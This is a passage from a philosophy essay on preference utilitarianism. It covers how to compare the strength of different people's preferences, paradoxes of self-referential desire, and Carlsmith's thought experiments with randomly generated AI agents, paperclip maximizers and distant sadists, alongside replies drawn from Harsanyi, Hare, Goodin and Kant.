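| Total | 11 | 7 | 3 |

Apples win easily if the numbers share a unit. Without a shared unit, the benefactor has only three rankings, and a majority vote doesn't pick a winner. Alan and Chico prefer apples to bananas, Alan and Betty prefer bananas to cherries, and Betty and Chico prefer cherries to apples, so each fruit loses to another.

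Other rules based on rankings do little better. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, studies a group of idealized advisers whose moral preferences jointly determine what is morally better. He requires, among other things, that the rule respect unanimous preferences, treat all advisers alike, and compare any two options only by how the advisers rank those two. If there are more than two options and no limit on how much the advisers can disagree, only a unanimity rule meets his conditions. A benefactor who followed such a rule couldn't choose a fruit for Alan, Betty and Chico, because the three don't all agree about any pair.

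She therefore needs to know how strong each preference is. The usual way to measure how strongly someone wants something is to ask what risks they would take to get it. If Alan is indifferent between bananas for certain and an even chance of apples or cherries, then bananas are halfway between the other two for him, as the table shows. But Tomasik notes that this method does not fix the unit or the zero point. Alan's scores could just as well be 1, 0.5 and 0, which describe the same choices. The totals would then be 2 for apples, 2.5 for bananas and 3 for cherries, which reverses the order.

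In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, Adler recalls that most economists in the mid-twentieth century thought comparisons of well-being between people should be avoided. Some tried to judge policies by whether the winners could compensate the losers in money. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) object that this only hides the comparison, because it treats an extra dollar as worth the same to everyone, however rich they are.

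Few people doubt that we can sometimes compare one person's gain with another's loss. When someone gives $5 to buy a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region, the expected benefit to the child is far greater than the loss to the donor. A hedonist might explain this by comparing their feelings, perhaps with help from facts about their brains. But a preference theorist has only a separate ranking for each person, and no obvious way to put the two on a common scale.

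### Would you rather be Makena or Laurence?

John Harsanyi's solution was to assume that people have preferences about being one another. Suppose Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Each may also prefer being Makena, with her tastes, and eating meat to being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish, or the reverse. Anyone with such a preference has compared Makena's situation with Laurence's. If that person also has preferences about gambles over such situations, those preferences give both people's scores a common unit.

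Greaves and Lederman think that these extended preferences make more sense than critics have claimed. Makena can't literally be Laurence, but people do say things like "John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus." John can't act on this preference, but someone with an incurable illness can't act on her preference to be well either.

Greaves and Lederman doubt how much extended preferences can contribute to a theory of welfare. Harsanyi believed that everyone would ultimately have the same extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman argue that this is false if idealization only means being informed and rational in the usual, fairly undemanding sense. A scholar and an athlete could each know exactly what the other's life was like and still prefer their own.

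If people's extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them, and the benefactor faces her original problem again. Greaves and Lederman (2016) show in a companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences*, that a similar problem to the one about rankings arises here. They recommend looking for rules that let the comparison of two options also depend on how people rank other options.

Even if that problem could be solved, they argue that the theory must do at least one of three things: contradict people's preferences about their own lives, leave a huge number of comparisons undecided, or accept an odd circularity in how preferences determine what is better for whom. For example, Makena might think so highly of meat that she would rather be Laurence eating meat than Laurence eating fish, even with Laurence's tastes. If her extended preferences determine what is better for him, meat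 is better for Laurence although he prefers fish, which is the kind of imposition preference theorists were trying to avoid.

Voorhoeve raises the related difficulty that people care about which preferences they have and can change their minds about which are good to have. A contented man with simple wants may have most of them satisfied, but a poet who would hate to become like him won't accept that this makes him better off than she is.

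Greaves and Lederman also briefly discuss deriving comparisons from the structure of each person's preferences. One way is to give everyone's favourite option a score of 1 and their least favourite a score of 0. Alan then scores the three fruits at 1, 0.5 and 0, Betty scores them at 0, 1 and 0.5, and Chico scores them at 0.5, 0 and 1. Every fruit gets 1.5 in total, so the benefactor has no reason to choose one over another. This treats the three people equally in one sense, but it rules out Alan caring more about the choice than Betty, which most people would say he did if he was starving and she had just eaten lunch.

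A benefactor can often compare people's preferences without a complete theory of how to do so. She can be confident that the child's need for a net outweighs the donor's wish for a sandwich on any sensible scale. Her confidence comes partly from knowing how similar people are, so she can be less confident about Clippy. If the scale doesn't settle how many paperclips would satisfy Clippy as much as a cured toothache satisfies Joe, the benefactor has to choose a number, and that choice determines how much of her money goes on paperclips.

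### When people want each other to get what they want

Some preferences are about other preferences. When Bob wanted pleasure for Sally, the benefactor could work out Bob's score from Sally's pleasure. But people who love each other often want each other to get whatever they want. If Bob and Sally both want this, Bob's score depends on Sally's, which depends on Bob's.

Let *A* and *B* be two people's preference scores. Let *a* and *b* be what each gets from everything else, and let α and β be the weights they give each other's scores. Then:

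*A* = *a* + α*B*

*B* = *b* + β*A*

Putting the second equation into the first gives *A* = *a* + α*b* + αβ*A*, so:

*A* = (*a* + α*b*) / (1 − αβ)

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and the two people care equally about each other. One can also find their scores in rounds, starting both at 1 and repeatedly updating each score from the other person's latest one.

| Weight each gives the other | Score from the formula | Round by round |
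|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, … approaches 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, … approaches 10 |
| 1.1 | −10 | 1, 2.1, 3.31, … grows without limit |

A score of −10 for each person satisfies the equations, since 1 + 1.1 × (−10) = −10. But it would mean that two devoted people with good things in their lives were both doing terribly, and that another good thing for either would make both worse off. If the weights are exactly 1, the equations have no solution, because each person's score would have to be one higher than the other's.

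Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies when scores that depend on one another determine a unique set of preferences about who gets what. In the simple case where the weights are positive, they do if the weights each person gives to everyone else add up to less than 1.

Even then, the loop can greatly amplify the effect of what a benefactor does. Giving one extra unit to either member of the couple with weights of 0.9 adds 10 to the total, compared with 1 for a person whom nobody loves. Ann had an advantage over Ben because she had 100 friends, but one sufficiently devoted partner would nearly have made up the difference for Ben.

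### Saints and a man who wants a bad life

Carlsmith mentions a stranger loop from Trammell, a city of saints who want only whatever most satisfies everyone's combined preferences. If the combined preferences favour hospitals, every saint wants hospitals, and adding up their wishes gives hospitals. The same is true of paperclips. Any ranking of worlds would be consistent with the saints' preferences, so the benefactor can't use them to choose a ranking.

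If a city has 999 saints, who each score a world by the average of everyone's scores, and one other resident, Billy, who has wishes of his own, then the average *U* depends only on Billy's score *r*. This is because *U* = (999*U* + *r*) / 1,000, which gives *U* = *r*. Maximizing the average therefore means satisfying only Billy's wishes. A preference utilitarian is also a saint of this kind, as far as her benevolence goes. She can serve people only because most of them want something more specific than she does.

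*A paradox for some theories of welfare* (Bradley 2007) gives an example in which one person's desires are enough to create a contradiction if welfare is the satisfaction of desires. Epimenides wants an apple, with a strength of 5, and doesn't get it. He also wants his life to go badly, with a strength of 10. If his life goes badly, the second desire is satisfied, so his score is −5 + 10 = 5 and his life goes well. If his life goes well, both desires are frustrated, so his score is −5 − 10 = −15 and his life goes badly.

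Bradley describes Jeff, who has done terrible things and wants his own life to go badly because he thinks justice requires it. Idealizing Jeff's preferences might not remove this desire, since he could be well informed and have thought about it carefully.

Carlsmith expects many problems of this kind and has no general solution, but he doesn't think they count heavily against preference utilitarianism. He compares them to the liar paradox, in which the sentence "This sentence is false" seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true. Self-reference causes similar trouble for beliefs, and he wouldn't conclude from this that true beliefs can't be part of welfare. Heathwood makes a similar point about desires in *The Problem of Defective Desires*. If someone wants most of his desires to be frustrated, it can be impossible to say whether he gets what he wants, whichever theory of welfare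 is correct.

Bradley replies that this doesn't fully excuse the preference theory. Hedonists see nothing paradoxical about Epimenides, since his life can contain more pain than pleasure whether or not he wants it to. His wish becomes paradoxical only if welfare consists of satisfied desires. Bradley thinks theories on which true belief is part of welfare have a similar problem, so Carlsmith's comparison wouldn't reassure him.

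In *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, Davies (2023) describes a case in which Pythagoras dislikes the number ten and judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of his judgments about his own good were satisfied. Exactly nine of his other judgments about his good are satisfied. If this one is satisfied too, that makes ten, so it isn't satisfied. If it isn't satisfied, the total is only nine, so it is. The case is puzzling on any theory of well-being, but a hedonist can ignore it when she works out how well his life went, and a preference theorist can't.

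Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, suggests that desires can be satisfied to different degrees. If Epimenides' wish for a bad life is satisfied to degree 0.5, his score is −5 + 10 × 0.5 = 0, and there is no contradiction. A score of 0 puts his life on the border between good and bad, where it seems reasonable to say that a wish for a bad life is partly satisfied. Skow admits that the similar idea of calling the liar sentence half true is no longer very popular. Even so, his proposal makes it doubtful that cases like Epimenides' refute the preference theory on their own. Loops are a bigger practical problem when a benefactor deals with couples and saints, because she must decide how much of their concern for each other to count.

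### A machine that makes preferences

Carlsmith's more serious objection would remain even if we could compare the strength of everyone's preferences and nobody's preferences were circular. He imagines a machine that keeps producing AI systems, each with a different, randomly selected ranking of possible worlds. The systems will never see or interact with his part of the universe, but as a preference utilitarian he keeps rearranging it to suit them. He expects that he would eventually wonder why he wasn't building a utopia instead.

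A simple model, invented for illustration, shows how little each system would gain from his work. There are *N* agents and *M* ways the world could go. Each agent's score for each world is an independent random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A world picked at random therefore has an expected score of 0 for any agent, while a world that scores 2 is better for that agent than about 98% of the others.

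The benefactor picks the world with the highest total. Each world's total is the sum of *N* draws, so it has a standard deviation of √*N*, and the highest of *M* such totals is about √*N* × √(2 ln *M*). Dividing by *N* gives the average agent's gain:

√(2 ln *M* / *N*)

With a million possible worlds, the results are roughly as follows.

| Agents | Highest total | Gain per agent | Agents who do better than in an average world |
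|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | All |
| 100 | 53 | 0.53 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 530 | 0.05 | 52% |

The formula gives slightly high values, since the true figure for one agent is about 4.9, but this hardly affects the pattern. With 10,000 agents, the benefactor searches through a million worlds for the best one, and nearly half the agents would have been happier with an average world. For anyone whose values are unrelated to theirs, the chosen world is a random draw. That includes the benefactor, if she left her own hopes for a utopia out of the sum.

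A preference utilitarian can point to the column of totals, which keeps rising. Each of the 10,000 agents gains very little, but together they gain about a hundred times as much as the single agent did. If small benefits to many people can add up to something important, she has no reason to be disheartened. But Carlsmith objects because he feels he would be a hostage to whatever preferences happened to exist, not because he thinks her sums are wrong.

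### How much agreement helps

The gain per agent disappears only because the agents in this model have nothing in common. Suppose instead that any two agents' scores have a correlation of ρ, so that ρ is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The gain per agent is then about:

√(2 ln *M*) × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

As *N* grows, the second square root approaches √ρ instead of 0. With a correlation of 0.25, each agent gains about 2.6 however many there are. With a correlation of just 0.01, each of 10,000 agents gains about 0.5, ten times what they would gain if their values were unrelated.

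Humans share many preferences. Most want to be healthy, avoid pain and see their children do well. A preference utilitarian who served only humans would therefore probably not randomize anything, and might act much like a benefactor with a conventional theory of welfare.

The machine can still undermine this if it runs for long enough. If the scores of 1,000 people have a correlation of 0.25, it takes about 250,000 added agents with random preferences to influence the choice as much as those people do, because the random agents' wishes largely cancel out. Adding a million random agents reduces each person's gain from 2.6 to about 1.2, and adding 100 million reduces it to about 0.13.

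Agents who agree with one another have far more influence. In the model, about 500 agents with identical preferences would have as much influence as the 1,000 people. In another of Carlsmith's cases, he could save human lives, prevent animal suffering and help build a flourishing future, but building paperclip factories would satisfy more preferences in total because there are so many paperclip maximizers in distant star systems. The maximizers will never meet anyone on Earth or find out what he did. He says he would not build the factories, and concludes that he isn't really a preference utilitarian.

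These maximizers aren't random, so the two cases are different problems. Adding up preferences leads to a world that hardly suits anyone in the machine case, but with the paperclip maximizers it leads to a world that suits most agents very well and that Carlsmith would hate. More agreement would solve the first problem but could make the second worse, if the agents agreed on wanting paperclips.

A preference utilitarian can say that paperclips look arbitrary only from Carlsmith's perspective. The maximizers may find lives and animals just as arbitrary, and if he lived among them, he would want visitors to take his preferences seriously even if he were outnumbered. This is a fair reply to someone who calls paperclips a silly thing to want. It is less effective against a subjectivist who just doesn't want to sacrifice hospitals for them, since she doesn't think any fact about value requires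 her to. Excluding unconscious factories wouldn't help either, because Carlsmith could stipulate that the distant maximizers are as conscious and passionate as he is.

### Separate regions

Many agents can be satisfied at once if they care about different things. For example, the Clippies could fill their own star systems with paperclips while people on Earth built hospitals. Suppose each of the 10,000 agents in the model cares only about its own region, and the benefactor can choose among a million arrangements for each region. She can then pick each agent's favourite, and each agent gains about 5.3.

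But Carlsmith's maximizers want more paperclips anywhere, including on Earth. A benefactor could protect the hospitals by counting only what agents want for their own regions, but this would also exclude Joe's wish for a utopia he will never see, and Bob's wish that his sister not suffer if she lives far away. The benefactor would have restricted which preferences count in order to get the result she wanted, so she would again be imposing her will.

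An agreement might achieve something similar without excluding any wishes. If the maximizers and the humans could communicate, each might promise to leave the other's resources alone. But Carlsmith's distant agents have nothing to offer and no way to find out what happened, so the benefactor can't justify leaving Earth to the humans as her side of a bargain.

### The people who lose

When people want incompatible things, no way of adding up preferences gives everyone what they want. If the lecturer drives, he misses his bike ride, and if he cycles, John and Mary have to wait. Like the doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients, he can't pass the strong form of the golden rule test for everyone. Other ways of settling the conflict share this problem, but it still limits what the second horn can offer. A benefactor can avoid imposing her will on one person by serving all of his idealized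 preferences, but if she serves the total of everyone's preferences, she imposes her will on whoever is outweighed.

Some of them may not even prefer her help to no help. In the model, a person who was happy with the world as it was could easily end up with one he likes less.

Carlsmith suspects that preference utilitarianism attracts people partly because it seems to free the benefactor from having a will of her own. She can tell Clippy that she would love to make more paperclips, but that Staply and the others wouldn't like it. This is often a better answer than Granny could give Billy, because it refers to what other people want, and the benefactor would have helped Clippy if they had cared less. But Clippy can ask how she knows that Staply's wishes were stronger, and why she didn't use a scale on which Clippy's counted for more. Unless something other than the benefactor's own judgment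 fixes the scale, the decision was partly hers.

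## Can the suffering of one be outweighed by what others prefer?

When the lecturer gives in to John and Mary, he misses a bike ride. Carlsmith also considers someone who would lose far more if a benefactor added up everyone's preferences.

Carlsmith imagines a sadist who badly wants there to be suffering in a patch of desert that he will never see. One could reply that the sadist would always lose, because anyone who suffered there would have a stronger preference against it. But Carlsmith points out that nobody has said how strong the sadist's preference is, and that there could be many sadists scattered across the universe, all obsessed with this patch of desert and oblivious to what happens there.

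Suppose a woman in the desert has a preference against suffering with a strength of 1,000, and each sadist's preference has a strength of only 0.01. If there are 100,000 sadists, their preferences also add up to 1,000, which makes a tie. If there is one more, the benefactor should make the woman suffer. Only 101 sadists would be needed if each of their preferences had a strength of 10.

The sadists would get what they wanted, but they would never know it. If the benefactor left the woman alone, the sadists' lives would feel exactly the same to them.

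### Sand and paperclips

Carlsmith compares this with a case without cruelty. Many paperclip maximizers want to turn the same patch of desert into paperclips, while one conservationist adamantly wants it to stay sand. If the conservationist cares as much as the woman does, and each maximizer cares as little as each sadist does, the same table describes both cases.

| | Suffering (or paperclips) in the desert | Neither |
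|---|---|---|
| The woman (or the conservationist) | −1,000 | 0 |
| 100,001 sadists (or maximizers) | 1,000.01 | 0 |
| Total | 0.01 | 0 |

A preference utilitarian would probably let the maximizers have their paperclips. If she then refuses the sadists, her reason must be something that isn't in the table.

She might doubt that the numbers would ever match, since few people care about sand as much as they would about escaping agony. But some people care that much about things outside their own lives. Prisoners have endured torture rather than betray a cause, and a conservationist could be just as committed.

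*Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams 1982) describes a moral principle as a requirement to ignore certain kinds of information. On this account, a utilitarian who knows how much utility a person has takes no further direct interest in him. So a preference utilitarian who knows that a preference has a strength of 1,000 has no use for the fact that it is a preference against agony. That fact would make a difference in a separate welfare table, which a preference utilitarian doesn't have. Such a table would show the woman's life going terribly and the conservationist's going as well as before, at least if he never heard about the paperclips.

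If she treated the cases alike by protecting the conservationist too, one sufficiently stubborn person could veto what any number of others wanted, and she would no longer be adding up preferences.

### Hare's fanatic

Hare worked on a similar problem for much of his career. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he considers a creditor who thinks he ought to send his debtor to prison. As with the lecturer, his judgment must still hold if the two swap places, and most creditors would back down rather than accept prison for themselves. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* entry explains that Hare allowed for a "fanatic" who could escape the argument. A fanatic might be so committed to harsh treatment of debtors that he would willingly go to prison if he were the debtor.

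Hare later tried to close this gap by treating ideals as preferences. The fanatic's ideal gets no extra weight for being his own, so he has to weigh it against the debtor's wish to stay free. Other people's preferences usually outweigh a lone fanatic's ideal, but a strong enough ideal would outweigh theirs. In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Hare accepts that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, the Nazi ought to get his way.

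Hare thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had such intense desires. He also doubted that anyone would meet a case in which indulging a sadist was for the best. The victim's suffering normally exceeds the sadist's pleasure, the sadist may be able to find other pleasures or be cured, and indulging him has enormous side effects.

None of this helps the woman in the desert, because the sadists' preferences outweigh hers through sheer numbers, the sadists live too far away for anyone to cure or distract them, and Carlsmith can stipulate that there are no side effects. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, argues that Hare's reply is weak even on Earth. For any strength of hatred and any amount of suffering, some ratio of haters to victims would justify persecution. Given the violence of real ethnic hatreds, Chang sees no reason to assume that this ratio must be unrealistically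 high, especially if there are very few victims. With the figures above, the ratio is 100,000 to one, so the hatred of a medium-sized town would be enough to justify persecuting one outcast.

Hare's better reply is that our intuitions about strange cases are unreliable. Everyday moral principles have to be simple enough to teach and firm enough to hold under stress. Hare imagines an archangel who knows all the facts and can work out the best act in every case. The archangel would still bring up ordinary children on simple principles, chosen to work well in the situations they were likely to meet. Someone brought up this way would find torture repugnant even in a rare case where it was right, so her repugnance wouldn't show that the archangel was wrong.

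This could explain why two cases with the same table feel so different. Parents teach children not to cause pain, but they have no reason to teach them not to turn sand into paperclips. The explanation would be more convincing if our horror faded once we noticed that the usual reasons for the rule were missing, the way fear of a spider may fade when we learn it is harmless. But the main reason not to torture the woman, that she would be in agony, still applies.

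Also, Carlsmith is a subjectivist here, reporting what he cares about after thinking the case through. He doesn't mean his reaction as evidence for some fact about value that an archangel might see more clearly. To show that Carlsmith ought to care about every preference equally, Hare would have to rely on his argument from the lecturer's three preferences, which has its own gaps.

### Leaving some preferences out

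If the sadists' preferences are the problem, a benefactor could refuse to count them. Goodin (2010) writes in *Laundering preferences* that perverse preferences are a continual problem for moralities based on what people want. A morality based on utility alone has no basis for distinguishing feeding a starving person from indulging someone's sadism.

Harsanyi, whose essay also appears in the volume Sen and Williams edited, begins with the principle that only a person's own preferences can ultimately settle what is good or bad for him, which he calls preference autonomy. He idealizes these preferences, then excludes any that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they survive idealization. He excludes them because he thinks utilitarian morality rests on goodwill and sympathy, and no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige me to help him hurt someone else out of sheer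 sadism.

Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences is attractive, but it is hard to combine with preference autonomy. If a sadist's own preferences settle what is good for him, then another person's suffering in the desert is good for him, and goodwill towards him gives us some reason to want it. Harsanyi could deny that the suffering is good for the sadist, but then he would have to give up the unrestricted preference theory. If he instead accepts that it is good for the sadist but doesn't count it, he isn't giving equal weight to equal welfare.

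Carlsmith suspects that excluding the sadists again imposes the helper's own will. The point of counting everyone's preferences was to respond to other people on their own terms, and sadists are other people too. Harsanyi has no general rule for deciding which preferences to exclude. He mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, but says Nelson gave no clear criterion for it, and leaves the problem for another occasion.

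Excluding malice would also miss some cases. Suppose that 100,001 distant beings find a certain pattern of electrical activity beautiful and want it to occur in the desert. The pattern occurs only in a brain in agony, but they bear nobody any ill will. Satisfying them would make the woman suffer just as much as satisfying the sadists would. To protect her, the benefactor would have to exclude preferences because satisfying them harms other people, and then decide which harms matter.

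The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to external preferences, which are preferences about how other people fare. *Laundering preferences* quotes his view that political rights protect citizens' claim to equal concern and respect by prohibiting decisions that probably result from such preferences. The same worry about equality applies to the woman in the desert, who loses because she has enemies, much as Ben lost to Ann because he had no friends.

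We could explain the difference between the two desert cases by supposing that the benefactor ignores all preferences about other people and distant things. The woman's preference is about her own suffering, so it still counts for 1,000, while the sadists' preferences count for nothing. The conservationist's and the maximizers' preferences are all about a distant place, so they don't count either, and the benefactor has no reason to favour sand or paperclips.

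This rule doesn't require her to judge some wishes nastier than others, but for the same reason she must ignore both Bob's wish that his sister not suffer and the sadists' wish that the woman suffer. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng accepts this symmetry and argues that social evaluation should ignore unfelt concern for others, whether altruistic or malicious. A benefactor who agrees with him protects the woman, but she is again imposing her will on people like Bob.

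As a compromise, Chang suggests excluding the satisfaction of racist and malicious preferences unless this would mean going against what everyone prefers. Fairness would matter only when preferences conflict and somebody invokes it to protect her own interests. A benefactor could adapt this by ignoring external preferences only when someone who would lose out objects. The benefactor would then choose (b), 9 units for Sally, which she and Bob both want. The woman in the desert objects, so the sadists' preferences wouldn't count.

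This imposes less of the benefactor's will than a general exclusion does, but it allows a small change in the case to reverse her choice. Suppose that (b) would also reduce the pleasure of a third person, Carl, by a hundredth of a unit, and that he objects. The benefactor now has to ignore Bob's wish for Sally and compare only total pleasure, which is 10 under (a) and 8.99 under (b). She would choose (a), disappointing both Sally and Bob to spare Carl a loss he would hardly notice. Chang acknowledges that his proposals violate some conditions that social choice theorists impose, including continuity, but thinks those conditions are too restrictive.

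### Laundering preferences

Goodin tries to remove perverse preferences without appealing to outside values. *Laundering preferences* distinguishes output filters, which rule out certain results however many people want them, from input filters, which keep certain preferences from counting. A right not to be tortured usually works as an output filter.

The difference matters if the woman has broken her leg in a fall and the benefactor is deciding whether to rescue her. A right against torture doesn't settle this, and if the sadists' preferences still count, they count against the rescue. Goodin also argues that a state disrespects people merely by counting degrading preferences, even if their rights stop it from acting on those preferences.

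Goodin looks within people's own preferences for reasons to justify an input filter. One reason is that people's choices can misrepresent what they want, for example because they lack information. This doesn't apply to the sadists, since their preferences are already idealized.

People also have preferences about their preferences. Harriet, who wishes she didn't want her colleague to suffer, might thank a benefactor for ignoring that desire, but a wholehearted sadist wouldn't. Sometimes such preferences are only implicit. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt may have plans that depend on his staying healthy, and those plans could be a reason to discount his refusal. But the sadists' other plans needn't depend on anything that happens in the desert.

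Goodin also suggests that people might agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if everyone else did the same. The sadists know that they aren't in the desert, so they have little reason to agree. But he allows hypothetical agreements, so suppose that they didn't know this, and that each person had an equal chance of being the victim. With *N* sadists and one victim, the expected score for each person if the suffering went ahead would be:

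(0.01*N* − 1,000) / (*N* + 1)

This is negative if there are fewer than 100,000 sadists and positive if there are more. So people who cared only about their expected scores would agree to protect the victim exactly when adding up preferences would protect her. They might agree to protect her in more cases if they feared that others would meddle in their own lives, but Carlsmith can stipulate that nobody would.

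This kind of laundering relies on what people themselves want, so it doesn't impose the benefactor's will, but it also doesn't remove the preferences of wholehearted sadists. A benefactor who excludes those preferences has to appeal to something else, such as her own sympathy for the woman. She then imposes her will on the sadists, which is easier to defend than imposing it on Joe or Bob, whose wishes were harmless. But she can no longer claim that her only value is satisfying people's preferences.

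### Preferences that nothing outweighs

Perhaps the mistake was to give the woman's preference a strength of only 1,000. Tomasik considers a person who says he wouldn't accept even one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. Taken at face value, this means torture is infinitely worse for him than any pleasure is good. If the woman felt the same, no number of sadists with ordinary preferences could outweigh her preference.

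Tomasik doesn't think one person's infinite preference against torture should outweigh everyone else's preferences, so he would treat it as extremely strong but finite. The person may be misinformed about how bad the torture would be, or may give too little weight to pleasures in the distant future. But Tomasik takes the preference seriously, partly because few people make the opposite claim, that they would accept endless headaches and nausea for one second of bliss. He thinks this asymmetry is some reason to give suffering more weight than happiness.

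Infinite preferences also rule out small risks. If torture is infinitely bad, so is a one-in-a-billion chance of it, and no holiday could be worth that risk, but hardly anyone lives like this. Suppose someone would accept an extra one-in-a-billion chance of torture for a holiday worth 1 point to her. By the usual method of measuring preferences, torture is then at most a billion times as bad for her as the holiday is good. With a strength of 1 billion, her preference not to be tortured would easily outweigh the preferences of 100,000 sadists, but only tie with those of 100 billion.

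She might reply that she ignores risks that small. This may be reasonable for one person, but it is a dangerous rule for a benefactor. A benefactor who exposes each of 10 billion people to a one-in-a-billion chance of torture should expect about ten of them to be tortured.

Other beings could have equally absolute preferences about something else. Tomasik mentions a person who wouldn't accept an insult to her reputation for any amount of pleasure. The conservationist could feel that way about sand, and a sadist could feel that way about suffering in the desert. If two opposing preferences both have infinite weight, their sum is undefined. The benefactor could compare absolute preferences first, by counting how many people hold them, and use ordinary preferences only to break ties. But then two sadists with absolute preferences would outvote the woman.

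She could avoid this by treating only preferences against suffering as absolute. But people hold the other preferences just as absolutely, so she would be saying that suffering is special.

Another of Tomasik's cases suggests that suffering matters in its own right. He imagines a pig whose one overriding desire is to be tortured. The torture gives it agony and no pleasure, but its desire grows stronger. If only that desire counted, torturing the pig would be kind. Tomasik considers giving weight to the parts of its brain that register the pain as well as to the desire that controls its behaviour, which would bring his view closer to hedonism.

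### Small pleasures and unfelt wishes

Hedonism doesn't fully avoid the problem in the desert case, part of which comes from adding up gains and losses across people. Suppose that 100,001 spectators each get 0.01 units of pleasure from watching the woman suffer, while her agony counts for −1,000. The total is again slightly positive, so a hedonist who maximizes the sum would let the suffering continue. The pleasures needn't be cruel, since the hedonist would also have to let the woman suffer if this somehow gave 100,001 people slightly better breakfasts.

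Chang discusses two well-known objections to utilitarianism of this kind. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing a small minority was present made them uncomfortable, and asked whether their discomfort should count. Amartya Sen compared a government that takes money from a rich person to help a poor one with a government that lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. If each person has the same utility in both cases, a theory based only on utility gives no reason to prefer the first. Both examples involve benefits that people feel, so the objections apply to hedonism as well as to preference theories.

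| People who want the suffering | Sum of pleasure favours | Sum of preferences favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100,001 spectators who each enjoy it slightly | The spectators | The spectators |
| 100,001 sadists who never find out | The woman | The sadists |

The second row shows a problem specific to preference theories. The woman is in agony and nobody else's experience is any better for it, so a hedonist would refuse the sadists, however many there were.

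Both kinds of theory could avoid the first problem by not letting tiny benefits add up to outweigh a terrible harm. No single sadist's preference comes close to the woman's in strength, so even a trillion sadists would lose under this rule. But the problem of unfelt preferences would remain. Two sadists with preferences of strength 600 each would together outweigh her 1,000, and the rule wouldn't stop them because neither preference is tiny. Many would accept leaving her to suffer if that were the only way for two people to escape agony of strength 600 each, but this is much harder to accept for the sake of two sadists who will never notice the difference.

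A benefactor could therefore decide to ignore every preference whose satisfaction nobody feels or learns about. But she would then have to ignore a friend's wish not to have her diary read in secret, which is Tomasik's example. Hare thought that frustrating people's desires was against their interests even if they didn't know about it or had died.

The friend's preference is about her own privacy, while the sadists' preference is about what happens to someone else. A benefactor who adopted Parfit's Success Theory could respect the friend's wish for privacy about her diary and protect the woman in the desert, but she would also send Joe on his cruise.

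## Can an altruist respect people's wishes without serving every preference?

A benefactor who followed the Success Theory would protect the woman in the desert but send Joe on his cruise. A better benefactor would help Joe with his utopia, let Sally have the pleasure she and Bob both want her to have, and refuse the sadists. Several philosophers describe someone who would do roughly this. They mostly do so by denying that a benefactor should maximize total welfare or the total satisfaction of preferences, which leaves it less clear what makes her impartial.

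### Helping people with their own ends

Immanuel Kant argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that we have a duty to make other people's ends our own, provided those ends aren't immoral. On his view, a helper must go by the recipient's idea of happiness rather than her own. He makes an exception for young children, whom she may help according to her own idea of their happiness.

Joe's request fits this duty well. A utopia he will never see may not be part of his happiness, even as he understands it, but it is one of his ends. A benefactor who has made that end her own won't send him a cruise ticket instead. Bob's wish for Sally fits the duty for the same reason.

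The sadists' end fails the condition that an end must not be immoral. For Kant, someone who pursues an end through another person's agony treats that person merely as a means, because she couldn't possibly share the end. It makes no difference whether her agony would make the sadist's life go better, since Kant didn't think happiness was always good. Near the start of the *Groundwork*, he remarks that an impartial spectator could take no pleasure in the unbroken prosperity of someone without a trace of good will. A Kantian benefactor can therefore accept that each sadist would get what he most wants and still have no reason to provide it, however many sadists there are.

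Harsanyi also excluded malicious preferences, but he had begun by giving equal weight to everyone's welfare, so he had to explain why the sadists' welfare was different. Kant never says that every satisfied preference is good, so he has less to explain. But his test of what is immoral must not depend on total preference satisfaction. If an end were permissible whenever it satisfied more preferences than it frustrated, the sadists' end would be permissible if there were enough sadists.

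A subjectivist can't borrow Kant's test unchanged, because Kant thought it bound every rational being, whatever that being wanted. When a subjectivist calls an end immoral, she relies on her own idealized attitudes, and the sadists have different ones. She can still refuse to help them, but her only authority for refusing is her own values.

Kant's duty is also less demanding than it sounds. He calls it an imperfect duty, meaning that we must care about other people's ends in general but have some choice over whom to help and how much. A Kantian needn't spend her life rearranging the universe for randomly generated agents. She may add a tennis ball to the far-away box and then go back to her own affairs. But if two strangers ask her for help and she can help only one, the duty doesn't determine which, and someone who set out to give equal weight to equal welfare wanted an answer to that question.

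The duty doesn't always require her to follow the recipient's ranking, either. Kant allows her to refuse a request if she doesn't think the thing will make the person happy and he has no right to it. Suppose Billy is thirty and wants both the Xbox and the wildflower guide, but wants the Xbox somewhat more. Granny may decline to buy the Xbox because she thinks he will be bored with it in a week. She can then do her duty by buying him the guide, which also serves one of his ends, without giving him what he most wanted.

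### Sharing an end

The philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan argues in *Against Beneficence* (2008) that to love someone is to share her ends rather than to promote her good. In *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, Stern and Watts list her among the philosophers who separate love from care, where care means seeking another's good. David Velleman, whom they also discuss, thinks love is an attitude towards the person herself, not towards any result.

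If this is right, it weakens Granny's best defence, which was that people who love someone naturally have hopes for that person's life. A grandmother who shared Billy's ends would take some interest in his games. But few people would say a mother stops loving her adult son when she worries about his health more than he does. White allows for both attitudes in *Love First*, where loving someone partly means treating his interests as especially weighty reasons. These interests include his choices, ends and projects as well as his well-being. This account seems truer to how people love one another, but it doesn't give Granny a rule for cases where Billy's project is bad for him.

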